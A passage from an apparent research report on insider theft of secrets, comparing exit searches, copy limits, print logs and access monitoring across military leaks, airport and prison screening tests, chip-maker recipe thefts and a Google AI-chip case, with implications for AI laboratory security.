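The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the commander of Teixeira's wing, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also took Teixeira's intelligence group off its mission. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a wider review of how the Pentagon protects secrets. Based on that review, he told the department's components in July 2023 to assign control officers to account for Top Secret material and to plan for systems that detect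 electronic devices in secure rooms. He also had the department set up an office to oversee the monitoring of its networks for insider threats.

Document accountability addresses Teixeira's method more directly than device detection does. If he photographed the pages at home, as the Air Force investigators reported, a device detector at the door would have found nothing on the nights he carried them out. Document accountability would help only if the system registered each page as it left the printer, since an inventory can't reveal the loss of an unnumbered print-out.

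### Would exit searches have stopped them?

The best argument for exit searches is that all three had to carry an object out of the building. Manning took discs out repeatedly, so even guards who searched only occasionally would have had several chances to find one. Guards could have recognised Teixeira's pages more easily than anything the other two carried, because the pages had their classification printed on them.

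Searches can also deter people from taking documents. Teixeira reportedly changed his method because he feared that someone would notice him copying text at his desk. He must have thought it safer to walk out with the pages, and a real chance of being searched might have changed his mind.

Each search would have needed something that the site didn't have, though. Manning's base would have needed a rule that no disc could leave, because guards can find a disc but can't easily tell whether it holds music or cables. Otis would have needed someone from outside the night crew at the door at night. Snowden's case is the hardest, because a search good enough to find a memory card on every employee, every day, is much slower and more intrusive than a look inside a bag, and a single missed card could be enough to let the secrets out.

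Limits on copying work whether or not a guard notices anything. If Manning's computer had been unable to write to a disc, what she carried past the door would not have mattered. Even a limit on download speed would have helped. At one cable a minute for eight hours a day, downloading 250,000 cables would take about 520 days, and she was in Iraq for less than eight months before her arrest. Snowden also relied on bulk copying. The House committee heard that his files, if printed, would make a pile more than three miles high.

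The weakness of such limits is that some people need to get round them to do their jobs. Manning's work included downloading incident reports to plot them on maps. Administrators like Snowden move files all day, and they may also run the controls that are supposed to restrain them. The rising number of data transfer agents at the NSA suggests how hard it is to limit the number of people allowed to move data, even after a disastrous leak. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer to removable media would have addressed Snowden's method more directly than requiring two people in the server room. It could still have failed if the second person was as trusting as the colleagues who gave him their credentials.

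On balance, limits on copying would have done more than exit searches against Manning and Snowden, because both leaks depended on bulk copying and the objects carried out were either commonplace or tiny. The comparison is closer for Teixeira. Print controls would probably have prevented the photographs of whole documents, and a search for paper might have too. Neither would have reliably stopped the rewritten paragraphs he posted in 2022, which he could have memorized or carried out as a few handwritten lines. A report to security officials could have stopped those posts. The Air Force investigators concluded that if any of the three people who knew enough had come forward, security staff would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months.

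## Airports and prisons: how often screening finds small objects

Exit searches could have stopped Manning, Snowden or Teixeira only if guards had found the disc, the card or the pages. Intelligence agencies and research sites seldom publish how often their guards succeed. Airports and prisons provide the closest substitute for that data, because staff there search large numbers of people for small objects, and auditors and researchers have tested some of these searches. The detection rate is the share of prohibited items present that a screening step finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people or bags that it flags. Neither means much alone, since guards could reach a perfect detection rate by flagging everyone, including every innocent person.

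### Undercover tests at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at US airports. The inspector general of its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, sometimes sends staff through the checkpoints posing as passengers and carrying simulated weapons or explosives. These covert tests measure whether screeners pay attention and follow procedure, as well as whether the machines work.

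The best-known result comes from a leak that ABC News reported in June 2015. Undercover agents carried fake weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015). That is a detection rate of about 4 per cent. With only 70 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 per cent, which is poor even at the upper end.

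The official account gives no score, as the specific results were classified Secret (Roth, 2016). In November 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office told Congress that the results were consistent at every airport and that technology, procedures and people had all failed (DHS OIG, 2015). The tests covered eight airports, according to the Washington Times (2015). John Roth, the inspector general at the time, later testified that they targeted the screeners and Automated Target Recognition, software that marks suspicious spots on a body scan (Roth, 2016). He dated the tests to the summer of 2015, but ABC's story came out at the start of June, so the leaked score may come from an earlier round or from partial results.

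A second round of tests followed in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), lists weaknesses in equipment and screener performance but gives no numbers. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee, called the private briefing to members of Congress disturbing and reminded colleagues that it had to stay classified, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. Press reports put the failure rate at around 80 per cent, which the trade outlet IFSEC Global called poor but a dramatic improvement on the 95 per cent of two years earlier. If both unofficial figures are right, detection rose from about one item in 20 to one in five. No public source shows whether the two rounds used the same items or methods, so part of the rise could come from easier tests.

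The newest tests are even more secret, and no detection rate from them is public. The inspector general's office issued its final report on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let 13 people see it, none of them among the TSA's leaders. Investigators had questioned whether scanners could find threats hidden in footwear after the government began letting passengers keep their shoes on in 2025. In March 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that neither the department nor the TSA had told his office what it had done about the recommendations.

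The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and auditors have doubted their quality. The TSA found deficiencies in these tests in 2015, according to GAO (2019), the audit office of Congress. GAO left the results out of the public version of its report. An earlier GAO audit noted that the TSA had hired a contractor to validate its test data but did not track whether airport staff acted on national recommendations.

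These scores don't apply directly to a laboratory checkpoint. The airport tests used weapons, most of them presumably much larger than a memory card, and the testers probably knew more about checkpoints than an ordinary passenger does. An insider who walks through a research site's checkpoint every day would also know it well. The findings about human error and skipped procedures apply more readily to laboratories.

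### What each method responds to

Screening equipment responds to the physical properties of the object holding the data, and most of these are greater in a phone than in a memory card.

| Method | What it responds to | Effect of small size | Effect of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Metal, which disturbs the detector's magnetic field | Strong signal from a phone, weak from a card with very little metal | Clothing makes little difference |
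| Ferromagnetic detector | Iron and other magnetic metals | Works on phones, which have magnetic parts; a card has almost none | Clothing makes little difference, but distance does |
| X-ray body scanner | Differences in how much radiation materials absorb | Metal shows clearly; thin, light items are faint | Shows objects inside the body as well as under clothes |
| Millimetre-wave scanner | Radio waves reflected from the skin and from anything lying on it | A small, flat item changes the image very little | Works through clothing but not into the body |
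| Electronic-junction detector | Semiconductors, whether the device is on or off | Less material gives a weaker signal | Works only within a few inches |
| Radio detector | Transmissions | Size hardly matters | Useless when the device is not transmitting |
| Trained dog | The scent of chemicals on electronics | Trainers have taught dogs to find memory cards | Scent can escape from a hidden item, and can linger after it has gone |

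Operators can make most of these machines more sensitive, but this raises the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate. A metal detector sensitive enough to respond to a memory card would also respond to zips, underwired bras and keys. A manufacturer's detection rate is therefore incomplete without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

Guards also have to resolve most alarms themselves. A millimetre-wave scanner shows that something is lying against a person's hip but not what it is, so somebody has to pat down the area or ask the person to empty a pocket. With bags, the difficulty is often deciding whether a visible object belongs there.

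X-ray scanners show more than the other scanners, but they expose people to radiation, so a site could hardly justify using them on its whole staff every evening. Prisons in England and Wales use X-rays only when officers have intelligence or a reasonable suspicion that a prisoner is hiding something inside their body and no other search would find it.

### Phone detectors tested in a Pennsylvania prison

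Prisoners use phones to run criminal businesses and arrange attacks, so prisons have tested equipment for finding them. Research sites are concerned about the same kind of object. In the most useful trial, reported in Corrections Today (2016), officers at a medium-security prison in Pennsylvania used four hand-held detectors to look for hidden phones.

The two radio detectors performed perfectly only when a phone was making a call. Officers then picked it up from 70 to 125 feet away with no false alarms, and during patrols they found the signal within four minutes of entering the cellblock. When the phone was on but idle, the detectors usually registered its brief contacts with the network, but officers could not tell where it was. When it was off, the detectors found nothing. A radio detector would therefore not find a memory card or a recorder that never transmits.

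The junction detector found the phone in 94 per cent of cell searches, whether the phone was on or off. Its false-alarm rates were 28 per cent for non-electronic objects and 33 per cent for permitted electronics such as televisions. The ferromagnetic detector did worse. It found the phone in 56 per cent of searches, and its false-alarm rates were 76 per cent for non-electronic objects and 38 per cent for permitted electronics. The comparison is a little unfair because the ferromagnetic detector's makers intended it for searching people, and cells contain a lot of metal.

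After 60 days with the equipment, officers preferred the radio detectors. They saw little use for devices that worked only within eight inches, except in hard-to-reach places such as the inside of a concrete block. Elsewhere, a careful hand search would probably find a phone as quickly. At an exit, where people are in a hurry and nobody wants a thorough pat-down, a close-range detector may be more useful than it was in the cells, but the trial didn't test that.

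### Dogs that smell electronics

As many as 80 per cent of US states reportedly use dogs to find phones in prisons. For *Cell Phone Detection Canines for Contraband Interdiction in Correctional Settings* (2024), Shaffer, Russo and colleagues interviewed staff running such programmes in ten states. The dogs respond to two chemical compounds on the circuit boards of electronic devices, although many people believe they smell the battery. Trainers have taught them to find hard drives, USB drives and microSD cards as well as phones. In theory, then, a dog is the best option in the table for catching someone carrying out a memory card.

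A person who usually keeps a phone in her pocket will probably still smell of it to a detection dog after she has left it in a car or locker. For this reason, Massachusetts does not cross-train its phone dogs to find drugs. If it used cross-trained dogs on staff and visitors, they would respond to empty pockets and set off needless, intrusive searches. At a laboratory where everybody owns a phone, a phone dog at the exit might respond to most of the people leaving.

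Permitted devices cause a similar problem. After Florida gave prisoners tablets, officials judged the phone-sniffing dogs ineffective and ended the programme. Other states kept their dogs and had prisoners put their tablets on a table before the search.

Nobody has established how often the dogs find hidden phones. Agencies count the phones that dog teams recover, but a dog's response usually leads to a hand search, and either the dog or the searcher may get the credit. Some finds appear twice in the records. Shaffer and colleagues recommended a direct comparison of dog teams trained in different ways, and separate tests of the lingering scent. Handlers already hide phones for practice, so an agency that recorded the hits and misses would have a rough detection rate with almost no extra work.

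### Body scanners and gate searches in England and Wales

In 2019 the British government announced £100 million for prison security. The money paid for X-ray body scanners at 74 prisons and for fuller gate searches of staff and visitors at 42, with metal-detecting archways, hand-held wands and dogs. The Ministry of Justice's *Prison Security Investment Programme* (2023) reports that officers had carried out 434,968 scans by October 2023, of which 46,925 were positive and 14,298 inconclusive. *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study* (Ramzan, Harries and colleagues, 2024) reports almost 520,000 scans and over 53,000 positives by March 2024.

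About one scan in ten was positive, but that is not a detection rate, because nobody checked how many prisoners with negative scans were carrying something. A positive scan means that an operator thought he saw an object, and the totals may include mistakes and repeat scans of the same person. Officers scanned only people they already suspected, so the share of positives should be far higher than among employees going home.

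Ramzan and colleagues have some evidence that the scanners worked. Staff, prisoners and the prison service's intelligence analysts all thought the scanners had stopped some smuggling. The analysts also noticed more phones arriving in parcels of new prisoners' property. Phones show up clearly on an X-ray, so smugglers may have been avoiding the scanner.

Gate searches are closer to what a research site would do, because prisons apply them to their own staff. When officials asked prisons how often they used the new gate procedures, some said all the time and others said never. The funding had included extra staff, but managers who were short of people moved them to other duties. In the year to March 2023, almost 19 per cent of the support staff who commonly run the gates left the service, and at the end of that year about 42 per cent of those in post had less than two years' experience.

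*Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report* (Kerr, Sharrock and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews in 12 prisons that help explain the unevenness. New staff often learned the equipment from colleagues who hadn't mastered it, and some equipment went unused. Staff also said the gate was worse at stopping drugs than phones, because a metal detector doesn't respond to a packet of powder.

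These two evaluations seem to be the newest for England and Wales. In November 2025, a member of Parliament asked how the government had improved its searches, and the minister's written answer, *Prisons* (Richards, 2025), still cited the evaluation published in September 2024.

### Body scanners in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales scans every visitor before a social visit, so its figures are less distorted by prior suspicion. Barkworth, Chong and Howard (2024), in *Full body x-ray scanners at NSW correctional centres*, counted 392,300 scans up to October 2023, including 107,628 of visitors. Officers found contraband on visitors much more often in the week the visitor scanners arrived, and then less often. They recorded 0.2 incidents a week per 100 visitors before the scanners and 0.1 afterwards.

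The scanners made no visible difference to contraband finds among prisoners, which had been falling before the scanners arrived and kept falling for about a year afterwards. On average, officers recorded an X-ray or other electronic device as the means of detection in only 2.2 per cent of weekly incidents involving prisoners, compared with 6.2 per cent for visitors. Officers could leave that box blank, so the real shares may be higher. Prisoners and officers told other researchers that scanning was no better than a strip search at finding drugs, but they preferred it because it was less unpleasant.

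Finds attributed to visitors also jumped about a year earlier, when the state began scanning prisoners. Barkworth and colleagues think that officers were finding items when they scanned prisoners after visits and concluding that the visitors had handed them over. A search after a meeting, such as an exit check, can therefore find items that an earlier search missed.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

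Suppose 3,000 people work at a research site and each leaves once a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 750,000 exits. Suppose also that one of those exits is a theft, and that the exit check finds the stolen item 80 per cent of the time and flags innocent people 2 per cent of the time. Both rates are better than most of the results above.

In a year the check would produce about 15,000 false alarms, or 60 every working day, and at most one true alarm. If guards needed ten minutes to resolve each false alarm, they would spend ten hours a day on them. The check would flag the average employee five times a year. The chance that any given alarm was the theft would be about 1 in 18,750. After dealing with thousands of forgotten key rings, guards might well wave the thief through.

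Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect check would catch only one thief. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million before half of the alarms were real. Even with ten thefts a year, only about 1 alarm in 1,900 would be genuine.

A second check on the people flagged reduces false alarms. If it cleared 95 per cent of the innocent and still flagged 90 per cent of the guilty, 750 false alarms would remain, or three a day, but the chance of catching the thief would drop from 80 to 72 per cent.

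In this arithmetic, an alarm is false whenever the person is innocent of theft. At a site that bans personal storage, some of those alarms would be correct, because a memory card forgotten in a coat is still a prohibited item. Phone lockers reduce the number of such alarms, unless the site relies on dogs that respond to the scent a device leaves behind.

### Searching one exit in ten

Random inspection reduces guards' work and, as the one-in-twenty example for classified buildings showed, works best against repeated trips. If guards search a share *s* of exits and find the item in a share *d* of the searches where it is present, the chance of catching someone on one trip is *s* × *d*. The chance of catching them at least once in *n* trips is 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ.

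If a tenth of exits are searched and a search finds the object 80 per cent of the time, the risk of being caught is 8 per cent on one trip and 57 per cent over ten trips. The next table keeps the search rate at one in ten and changes only the detection rate. The measured detection rates come from tests on other objects in other places, so they are only illustrations.

| Detection rate in a search | One trip | Ten trips |
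|---|---|---|
| 100% (perfect) | 10% | 65% |
| 94% (junction detector, Pennsylvania) | 9.4% | 63% |
| 80% (assumed) | 8% | 57% |
| 56% (ferromagnetic detector, Pennsylvania) | 5.6% | 44% |
| 4% (leaked US airport score, 2015) | 0.4% | 4% |

Once detection is reasonably good, searching more people helps more than improving detection further. At 80 per cent detection, doubling searches to one exit in five would raise the chance of finding an object at least once in ten trips from 57 to 83 per cent. At airport-like detection rates, doubling searches would also roughly double the chance, but it would still be tiny.

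Random inspection also cuts false alarms to about 1,500 a year, or six a working day. But each alarm is no more likely to be real, because the chance of catching the thief falls by the same factor. A site that searches a tenth of its exits does a tenth of the work but misses 92 per cent of single-trip thefts.

The formula treats each search as independent, which may overstate the chance of detection. If the detector misses a type of object once, it will probably miss it every time. Suppose the 80 per cent means that guards always find four types of object out of five and never find the fifth. The ten-trip figure then drops from 57 to 52 per cent, and it could not exceed 80 per cent however many trips were made.

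A site also needs to know its own detection rate to use the formula, and the only convincing way to measure it is to send people through with test items, as the inspector general does. Guards who found five test items out of five could still have a true detection rate of 55 per cent. The site would need 14 finds in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was above 80 per cent.

### Deterrence

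Screening can also deter people who expect to be caught. Imagine 100 employees who would each try to carry out data in a single trip. Random searches with an 8 per cent chance of catching each one would stop eight of them. If the prospect of a search persuaded half of the 100 to give up, deterrence would prevent 50 thefts, guards would catch four of the remaining employees, and 46 would succeed. The one-half figure is invented, and the case for random inspection at a research site depends heavily on the real proportion deterred.

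None of these trials measured deterrence. Staff and prisoners in England and Wales told Kerr and colleagues that the new searches put people off smuggling, but that is evidence of what they believed. The jump and fall in New South Wales is what one would expect if visitors had learned about the scanners and stopped bringing things in. But the scanners arrived as the state was easing its longest Covid lockdown, when visits were at about a fifth of their usual number. Barkworth and colleagues had no comparable prisons without scanners, and they didn't try to isolate cause and effect.

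The number of finds alone can't show how well screening works, because a fall in finds may mean fewer attempts or worse searching. Ramzan and colleagues faced this problem in England and Wales, where the government had put scanners into every closed men's prison at about the same time, leaving none for comparison. The pandemic then probably disrupted smuggling more than the scanners did.

Some people deterred by searches will try another route. British prison staff described smugglers turning to drones and throwing packages over the wall, and officials expected prisoners to put more pressure on staff to bring things in. Similarly, a research-site employee deterred from carrying a memory card past the guards might send the file over the network instead. A site that measured only what its guards found would wrongly count this as a success.

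Indirect measures could work better. Shaffer and colleagues suggest comparing prisoners' use of the official telephones before and after dogs arrive, since people who lose access to smuggled phones should go back to the legal ones. A research site could likewise compare attempts to copy files to portable storage before and after searches begin, and could start searches at one building some months before another to provide a comparison.

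## Chip makers: locked phone cameras, exit gates and copied process recipes

Some of the strictest commercial checkpoints are at chip factories, where the most valuable secret is the process recipe, the steps and machine settings that turn a blank silicon wafer into working chips. A rival can buy similar machines, but finding the right settings takes years of trial and error. Samsung's Process Recipe Plan lists roughly 600 steps with their temperatures and pressures, according to TechSpot. A recipe fits in a small file, so it is more like an AI company's algorithmic insights than its model weights.

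TSMC in Taiwan makes chips to other companies' designs, and Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea are leading makers of memory chips. Courts have convicted former employees of all three in cases involving stolen manufacturing secrets. The thieves printed the material, photographed screens showing it or, allegedly, copied it out by hand.

### Controls at the factory gate

Chip plants in both countries have a reputation for strict gates, but the companies publish little about how the gates work. TSMC's *Information Security* lists "personnel and physical security" among ten priorities but doesn't mention phones, bags or paper. On another page, TSMC says that ten of its factories had passed a German government agency's site certification by February 2024. The certification covers wafers, storage, shipping and scrap as well as computer systems, so it is only partly relevant to whether an engineer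 could copy a recipe.

A plant can ban phones or let people keep them with the camera locked by software. The lock turns on when people check in at the gate and has to turn off when they check out, because few employees would let an employer disable their camera at home. Guards only have to confirm that the lock is on and don't need to look at anyone's pictures. People can still make calls, which the Pentagon's phone ban prevents.

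Some exit gates detect marked paper instead of metal. The site fills its printers with paper containing a thin metallic or magnetic strip, which sets off the gate much as a security tag does in a shop. A guard can then tell that a page came from a company printer without reading it, which makes searching for documents much easier. The method works only where the company uses marked paper and has a gate at the exit.

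SK hynix told Bizhankook for *"Lured by a Sweet Job Offer…" How Internal Audits Saved HKMG* that it bans USB drives and other storage media, and that it records the content of print-outs, who printed them and where they are used. The exit gate alerts a guard that a page is leaving, and the print log helps identify the page. A bag check can catch a thick bundle of paper but easily miss a folded sheet.

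### SK hynix: 4,000 pages in a shopping bag

The defendant in the best-known SK hynix case, a Chinese national, joined the company in 2013 and analysed faulty chips. She worked with corporate customers at its Chinese branch from 2020 to 2022, then took a better-paid job at Huawei. Before leaving, she printed about 4,000 pages on solving manufacturing problems, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 1.5 years in prison* (2024). SK hynix banned storage devices at the time, which may explain why she used paper, and it kept thorough print logs.

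Bizhankook gives more detail, but its article is a dramatised reconstruction, machine-translated from Korean, so its scenes are weaker evidence than the court's rulings. According to the article, she printed 1,309 documents in late June 2022 at the Shanghai office, which, unlike headquarters, had no security checkpoints, and carried them out in a shopping bag in the early evening.

PhoneArena's *Ex-SK hynix employee gets jail term after stealing company secrets* says she printed about 300 pages a day over four days, which totals only 1,200. The accounts would agree if the 300 were documents, not pages, because 1,309 documents over four days is about 330 documents, or 1,000 pages, a day. A thousand sheets of office paper weigh about 5 kilograms and make a stack about 10 centimetres thick. Even if she printed on both sides, any guard who looked in the bag would have noticed. But if guards had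 searched one in ten people leaving, she would have had about a two-in-three chance of getting out unsearched on all four evenings.

The print log triggered an alarm, but too late to stop her. SK hynix looks for jumps in printing by employees who are about to leave. By Bizhankook's dates, she printed the pages in late June, but her resignation became formal only in mid-July, when the security team questioned her. She said she had printed the documents to study them and had shredded them on the spot. The team found no shreds in Shanghai. Three days after the interview, she flew to China.

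The company could have used the same data to stop the printing. Its printers could have held any job that put someone far over their usual volume until a manager approved it, using only a count of each person's recent pages. Managers would have had to review some innocent requests, but few employees have a good reason to print 1,000 pages in a day.

Police arrested the former SK hynix worker in April 2024, when she came back to South Korea for a holiday. In November a court rejected her claim that she had printed the pages for personal study and sentenced her to 18 months in prison. An appeals court raised the sentence to five years in May 2025 and fined her 30 million won, about $21,500, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*. Bizhankook reports that the Supreme Court upheld this sentence in August 2025.

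A second SK hynix employee in China printed or photographed secrets about image sensors and used some of them in his résumé, according to *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, 2026). He had received job offers from companies including a Huawei subsidiary. According to Bizhankook's reconstruction, he first took out 186 printed documents over fifteen days, then used a tablet to photograph about 5,900 pages over five months from a work laptop he had taken home on the pretext of working remotely. His unusually heavy access to documents left a trail. He received 18 months in prison, and the Seoul High Court upheld the sentence in 2026.

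### TSMC: photographs of a laptop screen

Chen Li-ming left TSMC in 2022 for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Tokyo Electron already supplied TSMC with etching machines, which remove material from wafers, and wanted to supply them for the 2-nanometre process, TSMC's newest generation at the time. The journalist 王 (2026) reports in *台積電內鬼洩密案 智慧財產及商業法院下週一宣判* that from August 2023 to May 2025 Chen met former colleagues in external meeting rooms, restaurants and their homes, and asked them to bring their laptops. They logged in to TSMC's systems and he photographed the screens with his phone.

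Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes two of the meetings, based on the court's summary of facts. In August 2023, TSMC engineer Wu Ping-chun opened a 2-nanometre file on his work laptop in an external meeting room at the company's headquarters and let Chen photograph it. In May 2025, another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a confidential file remotely on his laptop at home and let Chen photograph it.

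Remote work therefore made at least one of the thefts possible, but Wu's case shows that it was not essential. At the meeting in TSMC's headquarters, a visitor evidently had a working phone camera. Strict phone rules on the factory floor did not help, because the engineer could bring the secrets to the visitor on a laptop. Ko's home had no gate and nobody to enforce a camera lock.

A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password to get into the company's database and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of sensitive files. An access log for those files would show the colleague's name, just as a badge log shows the owner's name when someone else uses the badge.

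Published counts of the photographs vary widely. TrendForce repeated an early press claim that Chen Li-ming had taken nearly a thousand. After the verdict, NOWnews' *快訊／台積電內鬼案宣判！4工程師涉國安法 主嫌陳力銘重判10年* put the leak at 12 pages of 2-nanometre secrets. 王 also gives a figure of about 12, but for the images Chen Wei-chieh supplied, so one report may have confused the two sets. 王 adds that Wu allowed three photo sessions and Ko one, which makes a total in the dozens more plausible than a thousand.

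TSMC caught the group through its own computer system, which in July 2025 flagged insiders who were opening confidential process files unusually often in a short time, according to the journalist 譚 in *台積電「二奈米竊密案」判決 3關鍵確立法律新紅線*. The company questioned people inside and outside, concluded that an outsider was obtaining data through contacts among its staff, and reported the case to prosecutors. It also gave them recorded images of the screens from when the files were open. Photographing a screen with a phone leaves no trace on the computer, but TSMC had a record of the files being opened.

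TSMC told Reuters that "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms" had let it identify the problem early, according to The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*. But the first photographs dated from August 2023, nearly two years before the alert, so "early" is an overstatement. Opening one relevant file for a visitor looks much like an engineer's normal work, and the system seems to have reacted only when the reading became frequent. 譚's account of the monitoring isn't an independent assessment either, because it relies largely on a prosecutor who was grateful for TSMC's help.

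The court gave its verdicts in April 2026.

| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Took photographs and obtained files for use at Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Copied secrets of the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometres | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files for Chen Li-ming to photograph | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened a file at home for him to photograph | 2 years |
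| Lu Yi-ying, a Tokyo Electron manager | Deleted data after the case began | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary | Failed to do enough to prevent the theft | Fine of NT$150 million |

On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected appeals by the two Chens, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The prosecution had to show that the defendants intended the secrets for use abroad. It argued that everyone in the industry knew Tokyo Electron would send such data to its research headquarters in Japan.

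Investigators found no sign that Wu or Ko had received money, so checks on their finances would probably have found nothing. Chen Li-ming was worried about losing TSMC's business, and the engineers were helping a former colleague.

The broadcaster 三立新聞網's *離職前翻拍「製程機密」台積電資深工程師觸重罪…他還被競業條款束縛* describes a separate case in which a senior TSMC engineer acted alone. He was about to leave the company when he connected to its server from a work computer and photographed secret files with his phone. TSMC found out and took legal action. He confessed, and the court suspended his sentence for two years on conditions that included paying NT$300,000 and obeying a ban on working for competitors.

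Camera locks at the factory wouldn't have prevented the photographs taken in homes. A company can block remote access to its most sensitive files, so that staff can read them only in rooms where cameras are banned. It can also display the reader's name across the page, so that a leaked photograph identifies who opened the file. Displaying names is cheaper and might have deterred Wu, who was doing a favour for a friend and had little to gain.

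### Samsung and CXMT: a recipe copied by hand

In September 2016 a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the company's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM, the working memory in computers, by hand onto 12 pages of notes and took them out of the building. The recipe ended up at ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Park is the subject of an Interpol Red Notice, a request to police around the world to find a wanted person, and has not been convicted.

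Prosecutors say the notes covered more than 600 steps, including gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on a wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* reports that Samsung had spent five years developing the steps. Few people could memorise that many settings, but copying them by hand is plausible. Six hundred steps on 12 pages is 50 a page. At 60 characters a step, the notes would come to 36,000 characters, or about six hours of writing at 20 words a minute.

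An engineer who copies a recipe by hand uses no phone, storage device or printer, so camera locks, device-detecting gates and print logs would not catch the copying. A gate that detects marked paper would respond only if the engineer had written on the company's paper. Computer records might show that the engineer had kept the recipe open for hours, but someone who works on the process has good reason to do that. A guard who searched the bag could find 12 handwritten pages but would need an engineer's knowledge to tell a recipe from ordinary notes.

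A site could ban all handwritten notes from leaving, so guards would not have to make that judgement. It could also issue marked notebooks and allow no other paper inside. That would be easier in factory clean rooms, where people already use low-lint paper because ordinary paper sheds fibres that can spoil chips. But engineers can also read recipes in offices, where a ban on ordinary paper would be much harder to enforce. Colleagues may be a better safeguard if someone follows up on what they notice, which Jack Teixeira's unit failed to do.

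Courts have convicted two other former Samsung employees who joined CXMT in 2016. One, surnamed Jeon, oversaw equipment investment there and received about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) over six years. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2026, according to Emirates 24/7's *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). He admitted the charges on appeal, and the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to five years, partly because he had testified in a related case and had not developed chips himself.

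The other, surnamed Kim, led CXMT's first phase of development. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025, and an appeals court reduced that to six. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, and in April 2026 he was sentenced to six years and four months and fined 200 million won. Kim could still appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. Other former Samsung employees at CXMT are still on trial.

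Jeon also testified that David Wang, then CXMT's chief executive, summoned Korean employees in late 2016 and demanded all the Samsung recipes they had. Wang allegedly threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Jeon was seeking a lighter sentence when he made this claim, so it should be treated with some caution. If he is right, Wang pressured employees to hand over secrets after they had left Samsung, when its exit checks could no longer affect what they had kept or remembered.

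### How far an AI laboratory can copy these rules

A ban on personal devices disrupts work less on a chip factory floor than in an AI laboratory, because production staff have to be where the machines are. AI researchers usually work on laptops connected to computers in distant data centres, and often away from the office.

The difference is smaller for the people who handle recipes. TSMC's engineers had company laptops, and some could open confidential files from home. The strictest rules were probably on the factory floor, but much of the valuable information was in documents that staff could read elsewhere. Most of an AI laboratory's insights can also be read elsewhere, and the laboratory has no factory floor to protect.

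Camera locks in an AI office would protect whiteboards, meetings and screens from visitors and opportunists, but would do much less against an employee who could open the same documents at home. Marked paper would probably help even less, since AI researchers have little need to print code. A laboratory that wants the protection a factory gate gives would have to keep its most sensitive documents in rooms on site. Thiergart and colleagues propose this with their Red Zone, but researchers could not work on that material anywhere else.

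Records of who opens which documents are easier to adopt, and they helped to expose the thefts at TSMC and the second theft at SK hynix. They may produce more false alarms at an AI laboratory. A process engineer probably works on a limited part of the recipe, so wide reading stands out. AI researchers often need to read shared code and colleagues' experiments, so a thief's reading could look like curiosity. Restricting each researcher to a few projects would make the alerts more useful but would slow the exchange of ideas that the laboratory depends on.

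Prison sentences may also deter chip thieves more than AI thieves. The heaviest sentences in these cases relied on special laws in South Korea and Taiwan that protect listed technologies. The second SK hynix employee, however, was acquitted over documents on hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips, because the court found that this technology fell outside the government's definition of advanced technology. A new AI technique could easily be missing from such a list when someone steals it.

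## Google: what badge records showed about stolen AI files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres by uploading them from his work laptop to a personal account, so he did not have to carry them out of the building. On at least three days in December 2023, while he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at his office in California. The badge log made it look as if he had come to work, but video from the entrance showed investigators that he had not.

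### How the files left

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that made AI chips run efficiently in its data centres, so his job gave him access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material into the notes program on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud storage.

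The stolen files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (the AI chips it designs itself), the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights.

Prosecutors raised their count of the files as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the count at more than 500, and the 2025 version put it at more than 1,000. By the trial, the count had risen to over 1,200 documents totaling 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. Prosecutors claimed that only 105 of those documents, about 2,400 pages, were trade secrets.

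At 200 kilobytes per page, a generous estimate even with thousands of screenshots, the 14,000 pages would come to 2.8 gigabytes. Under the cap of 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to send, but these files would take a little over six hours. Ding spent almost a year taking them.

### Nineteen months before Google noticed

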